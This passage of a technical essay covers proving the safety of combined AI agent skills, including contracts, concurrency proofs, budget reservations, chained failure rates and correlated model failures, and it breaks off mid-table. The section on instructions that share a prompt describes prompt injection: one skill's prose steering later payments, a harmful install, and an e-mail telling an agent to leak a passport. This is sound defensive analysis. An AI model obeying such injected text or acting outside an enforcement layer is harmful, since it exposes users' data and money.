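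Lamport goes further in a paper subtitled "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". He argues that splitting a proof by components only adds work, because the prover must invent the assumptions and still go through the same steps. One of the two exceptions he allows is when the pieces become small enough for a model checker to check automatically. In one such project, researchers verified a multiplier circuit in which four small multipliers make one of twice the width, so a single argument about doubling covers every size.

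Lamport's other exception is a component that people will use in several different systems, such as a skill. Nobody can check the whole system in advance because it doesn't exist yet, so the component needs a contract. A skill library therefore has a reason to use contracts even if they are no faster than checking each finished agent as a whole. In 1997, he thought this exception was unlikely to be a practical concern within 15 years, because engineers rarely wrote formal specifications.

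A skill library will get the speed as well only if its skills have narrow interfaces. `pay` and `archive` interact only through the records of each invoice, which suits the method. But a language model's working text is a very wide interface, because it can carry anything from one skill's output into the next skill's arguments.

### Models that write the contracts

Language models can now do some of the work that limited Henzinger and colleagues. *ConVer* (2026) presents a tool that uses a model to write a contract for each function in a C program, then checks the functions against their contracts with a conventional verifier. When a check fails, the tool revises the contracts and rechecks. It verified 82% to 96% of 45 benchmark programs, depending on which of three models it used, and more than 93% of the successes needed only one round. On 11 harder programs with many loops and recursive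 calls, it verified 55% to 64%. The best result, seven of the 11, came from using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and matched the score for contracts written by experts. On another set of hard programs, the tool verified 46% to 62%, and the more capable models tended to do better.

Models have quickly become better at writing proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on DafnyBench, a test in which a model must restore the missing proof hints in a program, rose from about 68% to 89%. At least one of the models tested could solve about 96% of the tasks. But the tasks are local repairs with the specification already supplied, so they don't measure whether a model can divide a large project into parts and find the assumptions that connect them. *Re:Form* (2025) also casts doubt on whether DafnyBench measures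 general ability, because a little extra training raised scores so much. It introduces another test, with programs made of several cooperating functions, to measure reasoning about combinations.

None of this overturns the finding of Cobleigh and colleagues. High success rates show that models can write useful contracts, but not that checking a system in parts works on much larger systems than checking it whole. The closest recent comparison comes from a neighbouring problem, in which a program reconstructs a model of a timed system by observing and testing it. In *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026), learning each component separately solved 51 test cases that neither whole-system method could, and failed on 13 that at least one of them solved. The gains came mainly in the two groups of larger systems. This is more encouraging than the 2008 result, although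 reconstructing a model of a system is different from proving the system safe.

Models can safely guess the assumptions that connect components. In the assume-guarantee rule, the assumption A appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, so a bad guess makes one of the checks fail. A failed check wastes computing time but can't produce a false proof, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the source of A. Quick guesses from a model could therefore replace much of the careful work that Henzinger and colleagues had to do by hand.

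Neither the property P nor the contract that a library publishes for a skill has such protection. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) tested models that turned plain-English descriptions of short programming tasks into formal contracts. Contracts that passed every test could still be wrong when a verifier considered all inputs, and the models' first attempts were sound only 66.7% to 81.1% of the time. A verifier can catch a contract that requires something the code doesn't do, but not one that requires too little. If a model wrote the contract for `pay` and omitted the requirement that other invoices stay unchanged, the proof would still succeed, and so would every later proof that used the contract correctly.

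## Skills that run at the same time and share state

The five short proofs that keep the office agent's balance at or above zero assume that calls happen one at a time. Agents often make several calls at once to save time, and `pay` is safe only if nothing else lowers the balance between its check and its withdrawal. If the balance is €100 and the agent pays two different €60 invoices in parallel, both checks can pass before either withdrawal, leaving the balance at −€20.

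| Step | First copy of `pay` | Second copy of `pay` | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks the balance and finds €100 | | €100 |
| 2 | | checks the balance and finds €100 | €100 |
| 3 | withdraws €60 | | €40 |
| 4 | | withdraws €60 | −€20 |

Either copy would have been correct alone, but together they break the company's first rule. Their steps can run in six orders, and four of those leave a balance of −€20. In the other two, one copy finishes before the other starts, so the second copy reads a balance of €40 and does not pay.

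Tests can easily miss this. If a copy takes a thousandth of a second between its check and its withdrawal, two copies will rarely overlap during a test. *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) argues for proving parallel programs correct partly because the harmful timing may never occur during testing. The gap between check and withdrawal can last several seconds if a language model looks up the balance in one call and orders the payment in the next.

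The same gap can break the rule against paying twice. If the bank responds slowly and the agent calls `pay` again for the same invoice, both calls may read the invoice as unpaid, and the company will then pay twice regardless of its balance.

### Checking one skill's proof against another skill's steps

One way to prove an ordinary program correct is to write down what is true before and after each step. Owicki and Gries extended this method to programs that run in parallel. They first prove each program as if it ran alone, then check that no step of one program can make a statement in another program's proof false. If the check succeeds, the proofs still hold when the programs run together.

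In the proof of `pay`, the statement between the check and the withdrawal is "the balance is at least €60". The other copy's withdrawal can reduce the balance from €100 to €40, making the statement false. When this happens, either the program is wrong or its proof uses a stronger statement than necessary. Here the program is wrong, because any weaker statement wouldn't rule out the withdrawal overdrawing the account.

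Owicki and Gries also give an example in which only the proof needs fixing. A variable x starts at 0, one program adds 1 to it, and another adds 2. The obvious proof of the first program says that x is 0 before its step and 1 afterwards, and the second program can make both statements false. They therefore weaken the statements:

- **Program that adds 1:** x is 0 or 2 before, and 1 or 3 afterwards.
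- **Program that adds 2:** x is 0 or 1 before, and 2 or 3 afterwards.

Each of these statements stays true after the other program's step. When both programs have finished, x must be 3, the only value that satisfies both final statements. The proof requires each addition to be indivisible. Otherwise both programs might read 0, and the later write would erase the earlier one.

The number of checks grows with the square of the library's size. A library of 100 skills, each with ten statements in its proof and five steps that change something, needs 100 × 100 × 10 × 5 = 500,000 checks, including those between two copies of the same skill. That is far fewer than the number of joint states, and a computer can dismiss most of the checks immediately, because a skill like `archive` never touches the balance.

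A bigger drawback for a library is that the checks need the finished proof of every skill. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, objected that a check that fails this late can expose a mistaken assumption that people have already built on. He proposed that each program's contract specify the interference the program can tolerate (its *rely-condition*) and the interference it may cause (its *guarantee-condition*). Both conditions compare the state before a change with the state after it.

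The rely-condition of `pay` is that the balance never falls before the withdrawal, and its guarantee-condition has to allow for the withdrawal itself, which lowers the balance. An engineer can therefore tell from the contract alone that two copies of `pay` must not run at the same time.

The library's owner could also write one condition for everyone, such as "only the payment service lowers the balance". Each author would then check a skill against this condition without reading the other 99, but each skill would be harder to prove correct. Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024), in *Reasoning about expression evaluation under interference*, point out that the usual proof rules let a prover copy a test from the program into the proof as a fact. Other programs running at the same time may change the variables in the test. After `pay` tests that the balance is at least €60, its proof can keep using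 that fact only if the rely-condition ensures it stays true.

Jones called his steps tentative and had applied them only to a narrow class of problems. They covered what programs do to shared data but did not yet address whether the programs might block one another.

### Skills that touch different records

Suppose the agent archives invoices 17 and 18 at the same time. Each call changes only its own invoice, so we shouldn't need to check whether the calls interfere. *Separation logic* turns this intuition into a proof rule.

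In *Separation Logic*, Reynolds (2002) explained why the logic is needed, using a program that reverses a list in memory. Without separation logic, the proof must state that the reversed part and the remaining part share no memory. If memory also holds another list, which the program never touches, the proof must state that this list shares nothing with either part. Each additional list makes the proof longer.

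In separation logic, P ∗ Q means that P and Q are true of separate parts of memory, so one symbol replaces all those statements. The *frame rule* then extends a small proof to a larger setting. The course notes *Software Specification* give it in this form:

If {P} C {Q}, then {F ∗ P} C {F ∗ Q}.

{P} C {Q} is a contract for program C with precondition P and postcondition Q. Under this contract, C also accesses no existing memory outside the part that P describes. Any statement F about the rest of memory that is true before C runs is therefore still true when C finishes, provided that C doesn't modify the variables in F.

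For `archive`, P could be "invoice 17 is paid" and Q "invoice 17 is in the archive". F could describe the other thousand invoices, and the proof wouldn't have to mention them. The contracts in the office table already assume that whatever they leave out stays the same. The frame rule justifies this assumption if the proof accounts for every record that the skill touches.

O'Hearn (2019), in a review also titled *Separation Logic*, describes the matching rule for programs that run at the same time:

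If {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}.

The two proofs combine unchanged, without checking one program's steps against the other's statements. O'Hearn reports that this kind of local reasoning works on very large programs. In 2019, Infer, a tool based on separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook, although it looks for particular kinds of error and does not prove programs fully correct.

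Two copies of `pay` don't qualify, because both need the same balance. One record can't lie in two separate parts of memory, so the precondition P₁ ∗ P₂ is always false and the rule guarantees nothing useful. The company could divide the €100 into two purses of €50 and give one to each copy, and the proofs would then combine without further work. But the company could no longer pay both a €70 invoice and a €30 invoice, even though it has just enough money for them.

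### Locks, transactions and deadlock

Another repair is to make the check and the withdrawal one indivisible step. Owicki and Gries write this as `await B then S`, meaning the program waits until condition B is true and then runs S before anything else can intervene. With the two €60 payments, one copy reduces the balance to €40 and the other waits for more money. Real systems usually do this with a *lock*, which only one program can hold at a time, or a *transaction*, a group of changes that a database makes all together or not at all.

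The proof must now show that every program takes the lock before it changes the balance. That includes any spreadsheet or accounting package that can change the balance without using a skill.

Locks can also cause *deadlock*, where skills wait for each other forever. For example, this could happen if the company adds a `refund` skill that locks the invoice and then the balance, while `pay` locks them in the opposite order.

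1. `pay` locks the balance.
2. `refund` locks the same invoice.
3. `pay` waits for the invoice.
4. `refund` waits for the balance.

Neither skill can continue. All three office rules still hold, and so do the contracts if they cover only partial correctness.

Owicki and Gries give a check for deadlock that reuses the statements from the existing proofs. For each place where a program can wait, the prover writes down what must be true while the program waits there. If the unfinished programs can never all be waiting at once, there is no deadlock. Here `pay` can hold the balance while `refund` holds the invoice, so both can be waiting at once and the check fails.

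The usual fix is to make every skill lock the balance before any invoice and keep both locks until it finishes. A skill that has locked the balance then never waits for an invoice, because no other skill can have one locked. The precondition and postcondition of `refund` don't specify this order, so the library has to include it in every contract.

A database can break a deadlock by cancelling one transaction, undoing its changes and trying again. This works for records the database controls, but the database can't take back a message that a supplier has already read, and a bank may not reverse a transfer. A skill that combines database changes with actions like these needs a proof of what happens if it stops halfway.

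### Two safety rules and one brake

Physical skills can conflict even when each has a valid safety proof and there is no timing problem. For example, a robot carrying a tray of glasses towards a wall at 2 metres per second might use one skill to prevent collisions and another to prevent spills. Both act on the same input, the acceleration u, which is negative when the robot brakes.

A robot moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The strongest braking available is 4 m/s², so the collision skill has a proof that full braking can stop the robot in time if the wall is at least v²/8 away. At 2 m/s that distance is half a metre, so the skill allows the robot to keep its speed until it is half a metre from the wall, and then requires full braking (u = −4).

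The tray skill is proven to keep the glasses upright as long as −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. Half a metre from the wall, no value of u satisfies both skills' conditions.

The robot may brake at only 1 m/s² to avoid spilling the glasses, so it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, or 2 metres from its full speed of 2 m/s. Once it is within 2 metres of the wall at full speed, it must either spill the glasses or crash, although both skills' conditions still hold for another metre and a half. A proof for the pair needs the stricter condition that the wall is at least v²/2 away, which appears in neither of the separate proofs.

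Even that condition doesn't help if a person steps out one metre ahead of the robot. Somebody has to decide in advance that the robot is allowed to spill the glasses, and the tray skill's guarantee then applies only when there is no emergency.

With more than two rules, which combinations need checking depends on the number of inputs. If there is one input and each rule allows a single unbroken range of values, checking every pair of rules is enough at any given moment, because if every two ranges overlap, they all share at least one value. With two inputs, such as steering and braking, three rules can conflict even though every pair is compatible. In both cases, the proof must also show that the robot never enters a state from which a conflict is unavoidable.

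### Certifying several agents' promises together

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies agents that learn while acting together. It uses *shields*, programs that remove unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses.

In their smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1, just as the only unsafe outcome in the office is that both copies pay. If each agent's choice must be safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1. But if the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

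A program can certify a whole set of such promises at once:

1. For each agent, it builds a small state machine that tracks whether the agent has kept its promise.
2. It combines these machines with a model of the environment and discards every joint state in which an agent has broken a promise.
3. It discards any state in which it cannot give each agent a list of allowed actions such that every combination of choices leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes.
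4. If the starting state remains and the promises together imply the overall safety rule, the set is certified.

The agents can then learn any behavior within their lists, and no combination of their choices breaks the rule. Their promises may depend on one another in a circle, which is sound because the promises are safety properties, as in Abadi and Lamport's theorem.

The guarantee holds under three conditions. The model of the environment must be finite and accurate about everything the promises refer to. Each agent must be able to work out its own list from what it can observe. Agents may switch to a different set of promises only between episodes, when the task restarts.

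Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In three of them, independent shields couldn't enforce the chosen safety rule. One was set in a warehouse, where an empty robot must not block another that is carrying a requested shelf. Whether the empty robot's move is safe can depend on what the loaded robot does at the same moment, so a shield that allows for everything the loaded robot might do may leave the empty robot with no permitted action. The rules about the tray and the wall conflicted in a similar way.

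Where independent shields did work, the new method earned higher rewards than they did and came close to the results of a single controller directing all the agents. In the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified up to 390, all before learning started. Each certificate covers the joint states of all the agents, so the method solves the coordination problem but not state explosion. Adding an agent also requires new certificates.

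*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) combines contracts with much less work, but only under stricter conditions. In its main example, a knight, a rook and a king press plates that open gates so that the king can reach a throne. A contract covers particular events, such as the first press of the yellow plate, and sets a time limit and a required probability of success. Two contracts can be combined only if they share no events.

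With this restriction, it follows directly that contracts combine, because each requirement concerns one event and combining contracts leaves every requirement unchanged. But the framework starts only one event at a time and assumes that idle agents don't interfere. Someone must also rule out impossible assignments, such as making the knight hold down two distant plates at once.

In three other simulated tasks, with five training runs each, the teams reached 100% success in the final evaluation, and the competing methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train. Klukas and Neary say that these measured success rates aren't certified lower bounds, and they leave running independent contracts at the same time to future work. Their result is good evidence that contracts make skills easier to reuse, but it doesn't show how to prove that overlapping skills are safe.

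### Reserving money and time

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) reserves money from a shared budget before the agent spends it, so the budget doesn't have to be divided into fixed portions. The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock, which runs each tool call only if the agent supplies a correct, machine-checkable proof that the call follows the agreed rules.

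The Airlock adds a payment's amount to a list of reservations before sending the request to the bank or card provider. If the reservations already total b and the budget is B, a payment of q needs a proof that b + q ≤ B. In the office example, the budget is €100 and the first €60 payment raises b to 60. The second would need a proof that 120 ≤ 100, which is impossible, so the Airlock doesn't request that payment.

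The reservation stays on the list even if the provider doesn't respond. A retry reuses the same identification number so the provider can identify it as the same payment. This prevents both the double payment and the overdraft, as long as the provider recognises repeated numbers and never charges more than the reserved amount.

The framework packages each service, such as payments or hotel bookings, as a module with its own proofs. Modules that keep separate state can be combined, but only if they also pass a compatibility check. The check requires that running one module causes only changes in another that the other's proofs already allow. For example, a shop may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module must allow for charges that arrive while it is idle.

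Compatible modules keep their guarantees when they run at the same time, so each pairing of a payment with a booking doesn't need its own proof. If two payment providers share a budget B, one rule across both modules must keep their combined reservations within B. Each provider's charges stay within its reservations, so the total charges stay within B too.

All of this depends on *isolation*, meaning here that the agent can act only through the Airlock. If it also has the company's bank password, it can pay €60 directly, and the list of reservations no longer matches the account. Ciliberto and colleagues consider allowing for such actions in the proofs, but if the agent could make an unsafe payment during any call, no call would be provably safe and the Airlock would have to reject every request.

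The paper provides machine-checked proofs of its framework but does not measure whether agents can find the required proofs quickly enough for practical work. Its construction covers one agent under one agreement. For skills that share resources more closely, it suggests separation logic and assume-guarantee contracts as possible extensions.

Some budgets shrink even while no skill is making a call. Suppose the agent rents computers at €2 a minute and needs five minutes to shut them down. With a budget of €100, it must start the shutdown by the time the bill reaches €90. In general, if b is the bill, r the rate, h the time needed to stop and B the budget, the agent must keep b + r·h ≤ B. If the agent checks the bill only every ten minutes, it can safely wait for the next check only if the bill is at most €70.

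Time is also a shared resource. Two robot skills that each take six seconds can each meet a ten-second deadline when run alone, but they can't both meet it if they need the same arm throughout. Their contracts have to state how long each skill uses the arm, and checking the deadline requires adding up those times.

### Instructions that share a prompt

Skills written in prose share the model's context, which holds their instructions alongside the results of earlier calls.

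Suppose the company installs a reporting skill with an instruction to give all amounts in thousands of euros. The model reads this instruction while it prepares a monthly report. When it then pays a €600 invoice, it enters 0.6 as the amount. This error occurs even though nobody changed `pay` and the reporting skill did its job correctly.

The contract for `pay` in the office table prevents this mistake by tying the payment to the amount due, so a correct `pay` has to take the amount from the invoice and not from the model. The contract for `send_message` has no similar requirement. If the reporting skill's instructions also say to include supporting figures, the next reminder to a supplier may include some.

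In Xie and colleagues' trials, a review skill's favourable report made most models far more likely to install something harmful. The trials tested what a skill returned, not the instructions in its folder, which might have as much influence because the model is supposed to follow them.

Neither the frame rule nor a rely-condition helps much with prose skills. To use the frame rule, a prover must know which part of the state a skill reads or writes, but a prose skill can affect every later choice the model makes. A rely-condition for `send_message` would have to describe which earlier text is harmless, and nobody knows how to write that down.

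The reporting skill can instead run in a separate model session that passes back only the finished report. The model that makes payments then receives the report but never the skill's instructions. If it needs only a total, the separate session can return a single number, which leaves much less room for interference.

The Airlock instead leaves the working text alone and checks the resulting action. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an e-mail that tells an agent to send a customer's passport to an outside address. The agent tries to obey, but the address isn't on the approved list, so the agent can't prove that the call is allowed. This check stops actions that break the agreement, but it wouldn't stop an instruction that persuades the agent to pay one approved supplier before another if both payments fit the budget.

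### When sharing is the task

In the office, most of the state is easy to separate. The agent can approve and archive different invoices in parallel, and one proof per skill covers any number of invoices. Only the balance needs a joint argument, which is short because the balance is a single shared number that changes in one way.

Two robots carrying a table are much harder to verify separately. Each robot's push constantly affects the other, and the task depends on this. If each robot had to be safe whatever the other did, neither could lift its end. An engineer would probably do better to treat the pair as one skill, `carry_together`, and verify its controller as a whole than to write detailed rely-conditions about forces and timing.

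The engineer can then use the frame rule for everything that the pair doesn't touch, such as another pair of robots in the next room. The joint proof is harder than two separate ones, but it is needed only once for each group of skills that interact. A library therefore saves more work when those groups are small. If every skill reads and writes the same working text, the whole library is one group.

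## How failure rates add up along a chain of skills

A learned controller will occasionally drop a table that two robots are carrying, even if engineers have verified the carrying as a single skill. Contracts that hold on every call cover chains of any length, as in the proofs about the office balance. Learned skills usually have guarantees that hold only with some probability, so each extra step adds another chance of failure.

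### What a 99% guarantee covers

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, define such a guarantee for learned controllers. Each skill has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The guarantee is that, for every entry state s,

P(the skill reaches an exit state in time, starting from s) ≥ p.

The definition above is stricter than an average. Suppose a grasping skill has an average success rate of 99% and fails only when the cup is lying on its side. But it will nearly always fail if the skill before it tends to knock cups over. Its owner can either count fallen cups as entry states and guarantee nothing, or leave them out and make sure that no earlier skill produces them.

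Neary and colleagues therefore let one skill follow another only if all the earlier skill's exit states are entry states of the later one. In one of their simulations, an agent must cross a labyrinth with lava in some rooms and reach the goal with at least 95% probability. Their program works out how reliable the skill for each room must be, trains the skills, and revises the plan if one falls short. It also correctly predicted that a combination of old skills would meet the requirement in a new environment, before the agent had acted there. But the program estimates success rates from sample runs, which can't cover every entry state when there are infinitely many.

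*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) replaces these estimates with proofs. Its method learns a non-negative danger score alongside each controller. The score is at most 1 in every starting state and at least some number λ in every unsafe state, and on average it falls at each step until the system reaches its target. The chance that this score ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ, so λ = 100 guarantees at least a 99% chance of avoiding unsafe states on the way to the target. Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which helps when a chain has many steps. The method needs an accurate equation for how the system moves, including its random disturbances, and that equation becomes part of the trusted base.

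Nobody has such an equation for a language model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a definition for language-model agents that distinguishes hard clauses, such as a spending limit, from soft ones, such as a preferred format. With probability at least p, the agent must get through a session without breaking a hard clause. It must also, with probability at least p, repair any soft lapse larger than a set size within a set number of turns. The value of p is a success rate over a particular mix of tasks, so it may not hold for a different mix.

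### Multiplying and adding

Suppose a chain has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. Even if they aren't independent, the chain's failure rate is at most the sum of the 20 individual rates, or 20%, so it succeeds at least 80% of the time. The success rate is as low as 80% only if no two steps would ever fail on the same run. If all 20 steps would fail on the same 1% of runs, the chain succeeds 99% of the time.

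| Steps | Success per step | Whole chain, if failures are independent | Whole chain, guaranteed by adding failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99% | 99% |

A chain of 100 steps therefore needs about 99.99% at each step to reach 99% overall.

Both calculations require every step to begin in a state that its guarantee covers. If a robot delivers cups but leaves 5% of them on their sides, the next skill has no guarantee for those cups, and the planner must count them as failures too. The calculations also assume that the chain suits the task.

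Multiplying the success rates doesn't require failures to be independent either, if each guarantee holds from every entry state. The next step then succeeds at least 99% of the time, whatever happened earlier. But "state" must include everything that affects success, such as a smudge on the robot's camera.

To show with 95% confidence that a skill is 99.99% reliable, failing at most once in 10,000 runs, an engineer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Showing that a finished 100-step chain is 99% reliable takes only about 300. Testing the skills separately is worth the extra runs only if they go into many different chains.

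### A second opinion from the same model

An easier way to make a step more reliable is to check its result. Suppose the office's invoices arrive as scans, and a model misreads the amount on 1% of them. The company has a second copy of the model read each scan, and pays only if the two amounts agree. If the copies make mistakes independently, both misread about one scan in 10,000, so the company has about a 99% chance of paying 100 invoices without a wrong amount.

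But both copies may misread the same smudged scans. If the second copy repeats 90% of the first copy's mistakes, wrong amounts get through on 0.9% of invoices, and the chance of 100 correct payments is about 40%, compared with 37% without a check.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often agents fail together across 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial jobs, such as applying a refund policy or screening against a watchlist, and ordinary code scored each agent's work. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in their code repository before collecting the results.

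The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized model from the French company Mistral. The second agent ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest. The figures in brackets are those expected if the two agents had failed independently.

| Second agent | Both succeeded | Both failed | Share of missions with any failure in which both failed |
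|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 59.7% (38.1%) | 36.3% (14.6%) | 90.0% |
| Smaller model, same company | 48.1% (29.9%) | 38.2% (19.9%) | 73.6% |
| Model from another company | 58.3% (39.2%) | 33.1% (14.0%) | 79.4% |

The two copies of one model failed together on 2,177 of the 2,418 missions in which either failed. Changing the model reduced this overlap, but less with Google's model than with the smaller Mistral model. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

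The overlap is lower partly because the smaller Mistral model failed 51% of its missions, often when the other agent succeeded, which reduces the overlap however closely the failures are linked. The researchers therefore used odds ratios, which are less sensitive to how often each agent fails. When the first agent had failed, the odds that the second failed were about 780 times higher if both ran the same model, 130 times higher with the smaller Mistral model and 110 times higher with Google's. The gap between 130 and 110 could easily be due to chance. Switching to another company's model made a clearer difference to the odds ratio in one of two smaller experiments, so it remains unclear whether switching helps.

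### Why sharing failures helps a chain and hurts a check

In a plain series, every step must succeed. Multiplying the two copies' success rates predicts that both succeed on 38% of missions, but both succeeded on 60%. When failures fall on the same missions, more missions have no failure, so the multiplied figure was conservative for these two agents.

A check has the opposite requirement, because it works if at least one of the two agents gets the answer right. If the two copies had failed independently, at least one would have succeeded on 85% of missions. In fact, at least one succeeded on only 64%, barely more than the 61% and 63% that the copies achieved individually.

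For two agents with success rates p₁ and p₂, the same number c (the covariance) describes both effects:

- P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c
- P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

With two copies of one model, c was about 0.22, which added 22 percentage points both to the chance that the pair got through a series and to the chance that both failed. A company that justifies a reviewer by multiplying failure rates will therefore overrate it most when the reviewer and the agent it reviews run the same model.

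But the experiment doesn't measure reviewing directly, because the second agent had its own job. Bad work from the first agent could make the second fail even if their models shared no weakness. In the two smaller experiments, the agents never saw each other's work. In one of these, a pair that ran the same model in every condition still had an overlap of 83% to 85%, which suggests that handing over bad work explains only part of the 90%.

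The 90% overlap is unlikely to hold for better agents. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, and the overlap fell to 29%. The second agent still failed on all 33, whereas independence would predict about two joint failures. The agents' failures were therefore still correlated, but the overlap depends heavily on how often the agents fail.

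Swapping the model also changed how capable the second agent was, so the study can't show whether two equally capable but different models would share fewer failures. The lead author is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the software whose certificates the study evaluates. The code is public, but the full mission logs are available only on request.

### Three ways to bound a longer chain

When a chain has more than two steps, the link between each pair of steps no longer determines how often the whole chain succeeds. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare three ways of calculating a *floor*, a minimum success rate that the chain should reach.

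Adding the components' failure rates and subtracting the total from 100% gives a floor on the chain's success rate, without assuming anything about how the failures are related. Four components that each succeed 75% of the time have failure rates that add up to 100%, so the floor is zero. We can't prove a higher floor from those four rates alone, because each component might fail on a different quarter of the missions, and every mission would then fail. With m components, the floor is zero whenever their average success rate is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 99% for 100 components.

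Reliability engineers often model the dependence between components by assuming that a single hidden factor, such as mission difficulty, affects them all. If three components each succeed on 60% of missions, and any two succeed together on 46.5%, the fitted model predicts that all three succeed together on 39.2%.

But given the same measurements, all three skills could succeed together on as few as 33% of missions. A and B succeed together on 46.5% of missions, and so do A and C. Both sets of missions lie within the 60% on which A succeeds, so they must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of missions.

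More data doesn't help, because the estimate converges on 39.2% when the true value is 33%. In simulations of this case, a floor that was supposed to be valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% of trials with 2,000. When the data came from the assumed model, the floor was valid in 94% to 96% of trials. An engineer cannot tell from the individual and pairwise results which of the two cases applies.

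One method is to search every possibility that fits the measurements using a *linear program*, a standard technique for finding the smallest or largest value that a set of linear constraints allows. The 33% calculation is a small example of this method.

1. List every joint outcome. Four components that can each succeed or fail have 16.
2. Treat the probability of each outcome as unknown, and require the 16 probabilities to add up to 1.
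3. Measure how often each component succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together. This gives ten measurements, each with a margin for sampling error.
4. Among all the probabilities that fit within those margins, find the ones that make "all four succeed" least likely.

The researchers set the margins so that all ten hold at once with 95% confidence. The resulting floor then also holds with 95% confidence, however the components depend on one another, as long as the missions are independent draws from the same mix.

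On 717 missions with four copies of one model, the linear program gave a lower bound of 24.6% on how often all four would succeed. Adding how often each group of three succeeded together raised the bound to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. Counting those successes directly would give a lower bound of about 50%, so the linear program is mainly useful when nobody has run the whole chain together. A library's owner could test small groups of skills on the same tasks and then bound the success rates of combinations that nobody has tried. The tests would have to match how the skills behave in the chain, including what earlier skills pass to later ones.

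However, the number of joint outcomes multiplies with each added component, just as the number of joint states does, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that a fifty-step chain is too long to bound as a whole. Engineers would have to bound shorter sections and then combine the bounds, which again lowers the guaranteed minimum success rate.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

No other team appears to have repeated the handoff experiment, but several have studied the same question in other ways. The question predates language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 programmers working separately from one specification wrote programs that failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

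Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated that study with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of 69 attempts using different models, tools and programming languages, 48 produced programs that passed a first screening. On a million test inputs, at least two programs failed on 429, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs, including some in each of the three languages, mistakenly computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

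Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit of voting, because more than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and most of the programs never failed. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit expected from independent failures remains when programs vote. Twelve models wrote code for 224 problems, leaving out those too easy or too hard to reveal differences. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When one model wrote all five programs, the share was only 24%. This agrees with the finding that changing the model helps but doesn't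 make failures independent.

The evidence from question answering is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, and more accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

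*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a small contrary case. Three models read official web pages listing the hazards of nine chemicals, ten times each. If failures were independent, the two weaker models would have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, one of those two models failed on only one chemical, so the result depends on which nine chemicals the researchers chose. Even in this case, voting did not clearly beat the best model.

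*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to testing a reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The comparison is less reliable because none of Song's records for the same-model reviews contain the original model output.

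For the scanned invoices, the company would do better to compare each amount with the matching order in its database, using ordinary code, than to use a second model. The order may also contain a mistake, but a smudged scan won't have caused it.

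## The program or model that chooses the skills

Comparing each scanned amount with the matching order would catch an invoice that the model misread, but not one that it read correctly and should not have paid. Suppose a manager tells the office agent on Thursday to approve a printer's invoice but hold the payment until some missing boxes arrive. On Friday a colleague asks the agent to settle the week's invoices, and the agent pays the printer along with everyone else. The invoice matched an order, the agent had approved it but not yet paid it, and the account held enough money. `pay` met its contract and the agent followed all three of the company's rules, but it made a payment that the manager had told it to hold.

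No certificate for a skill covers this mistake, because the orchestrator made it.

### Three ways to choose wrongly

Paying the printer is one of three faults an orchestrator can commit. They differ in what somebody would have to know to catch them.

| Fault | Example in the office | What a check must know |
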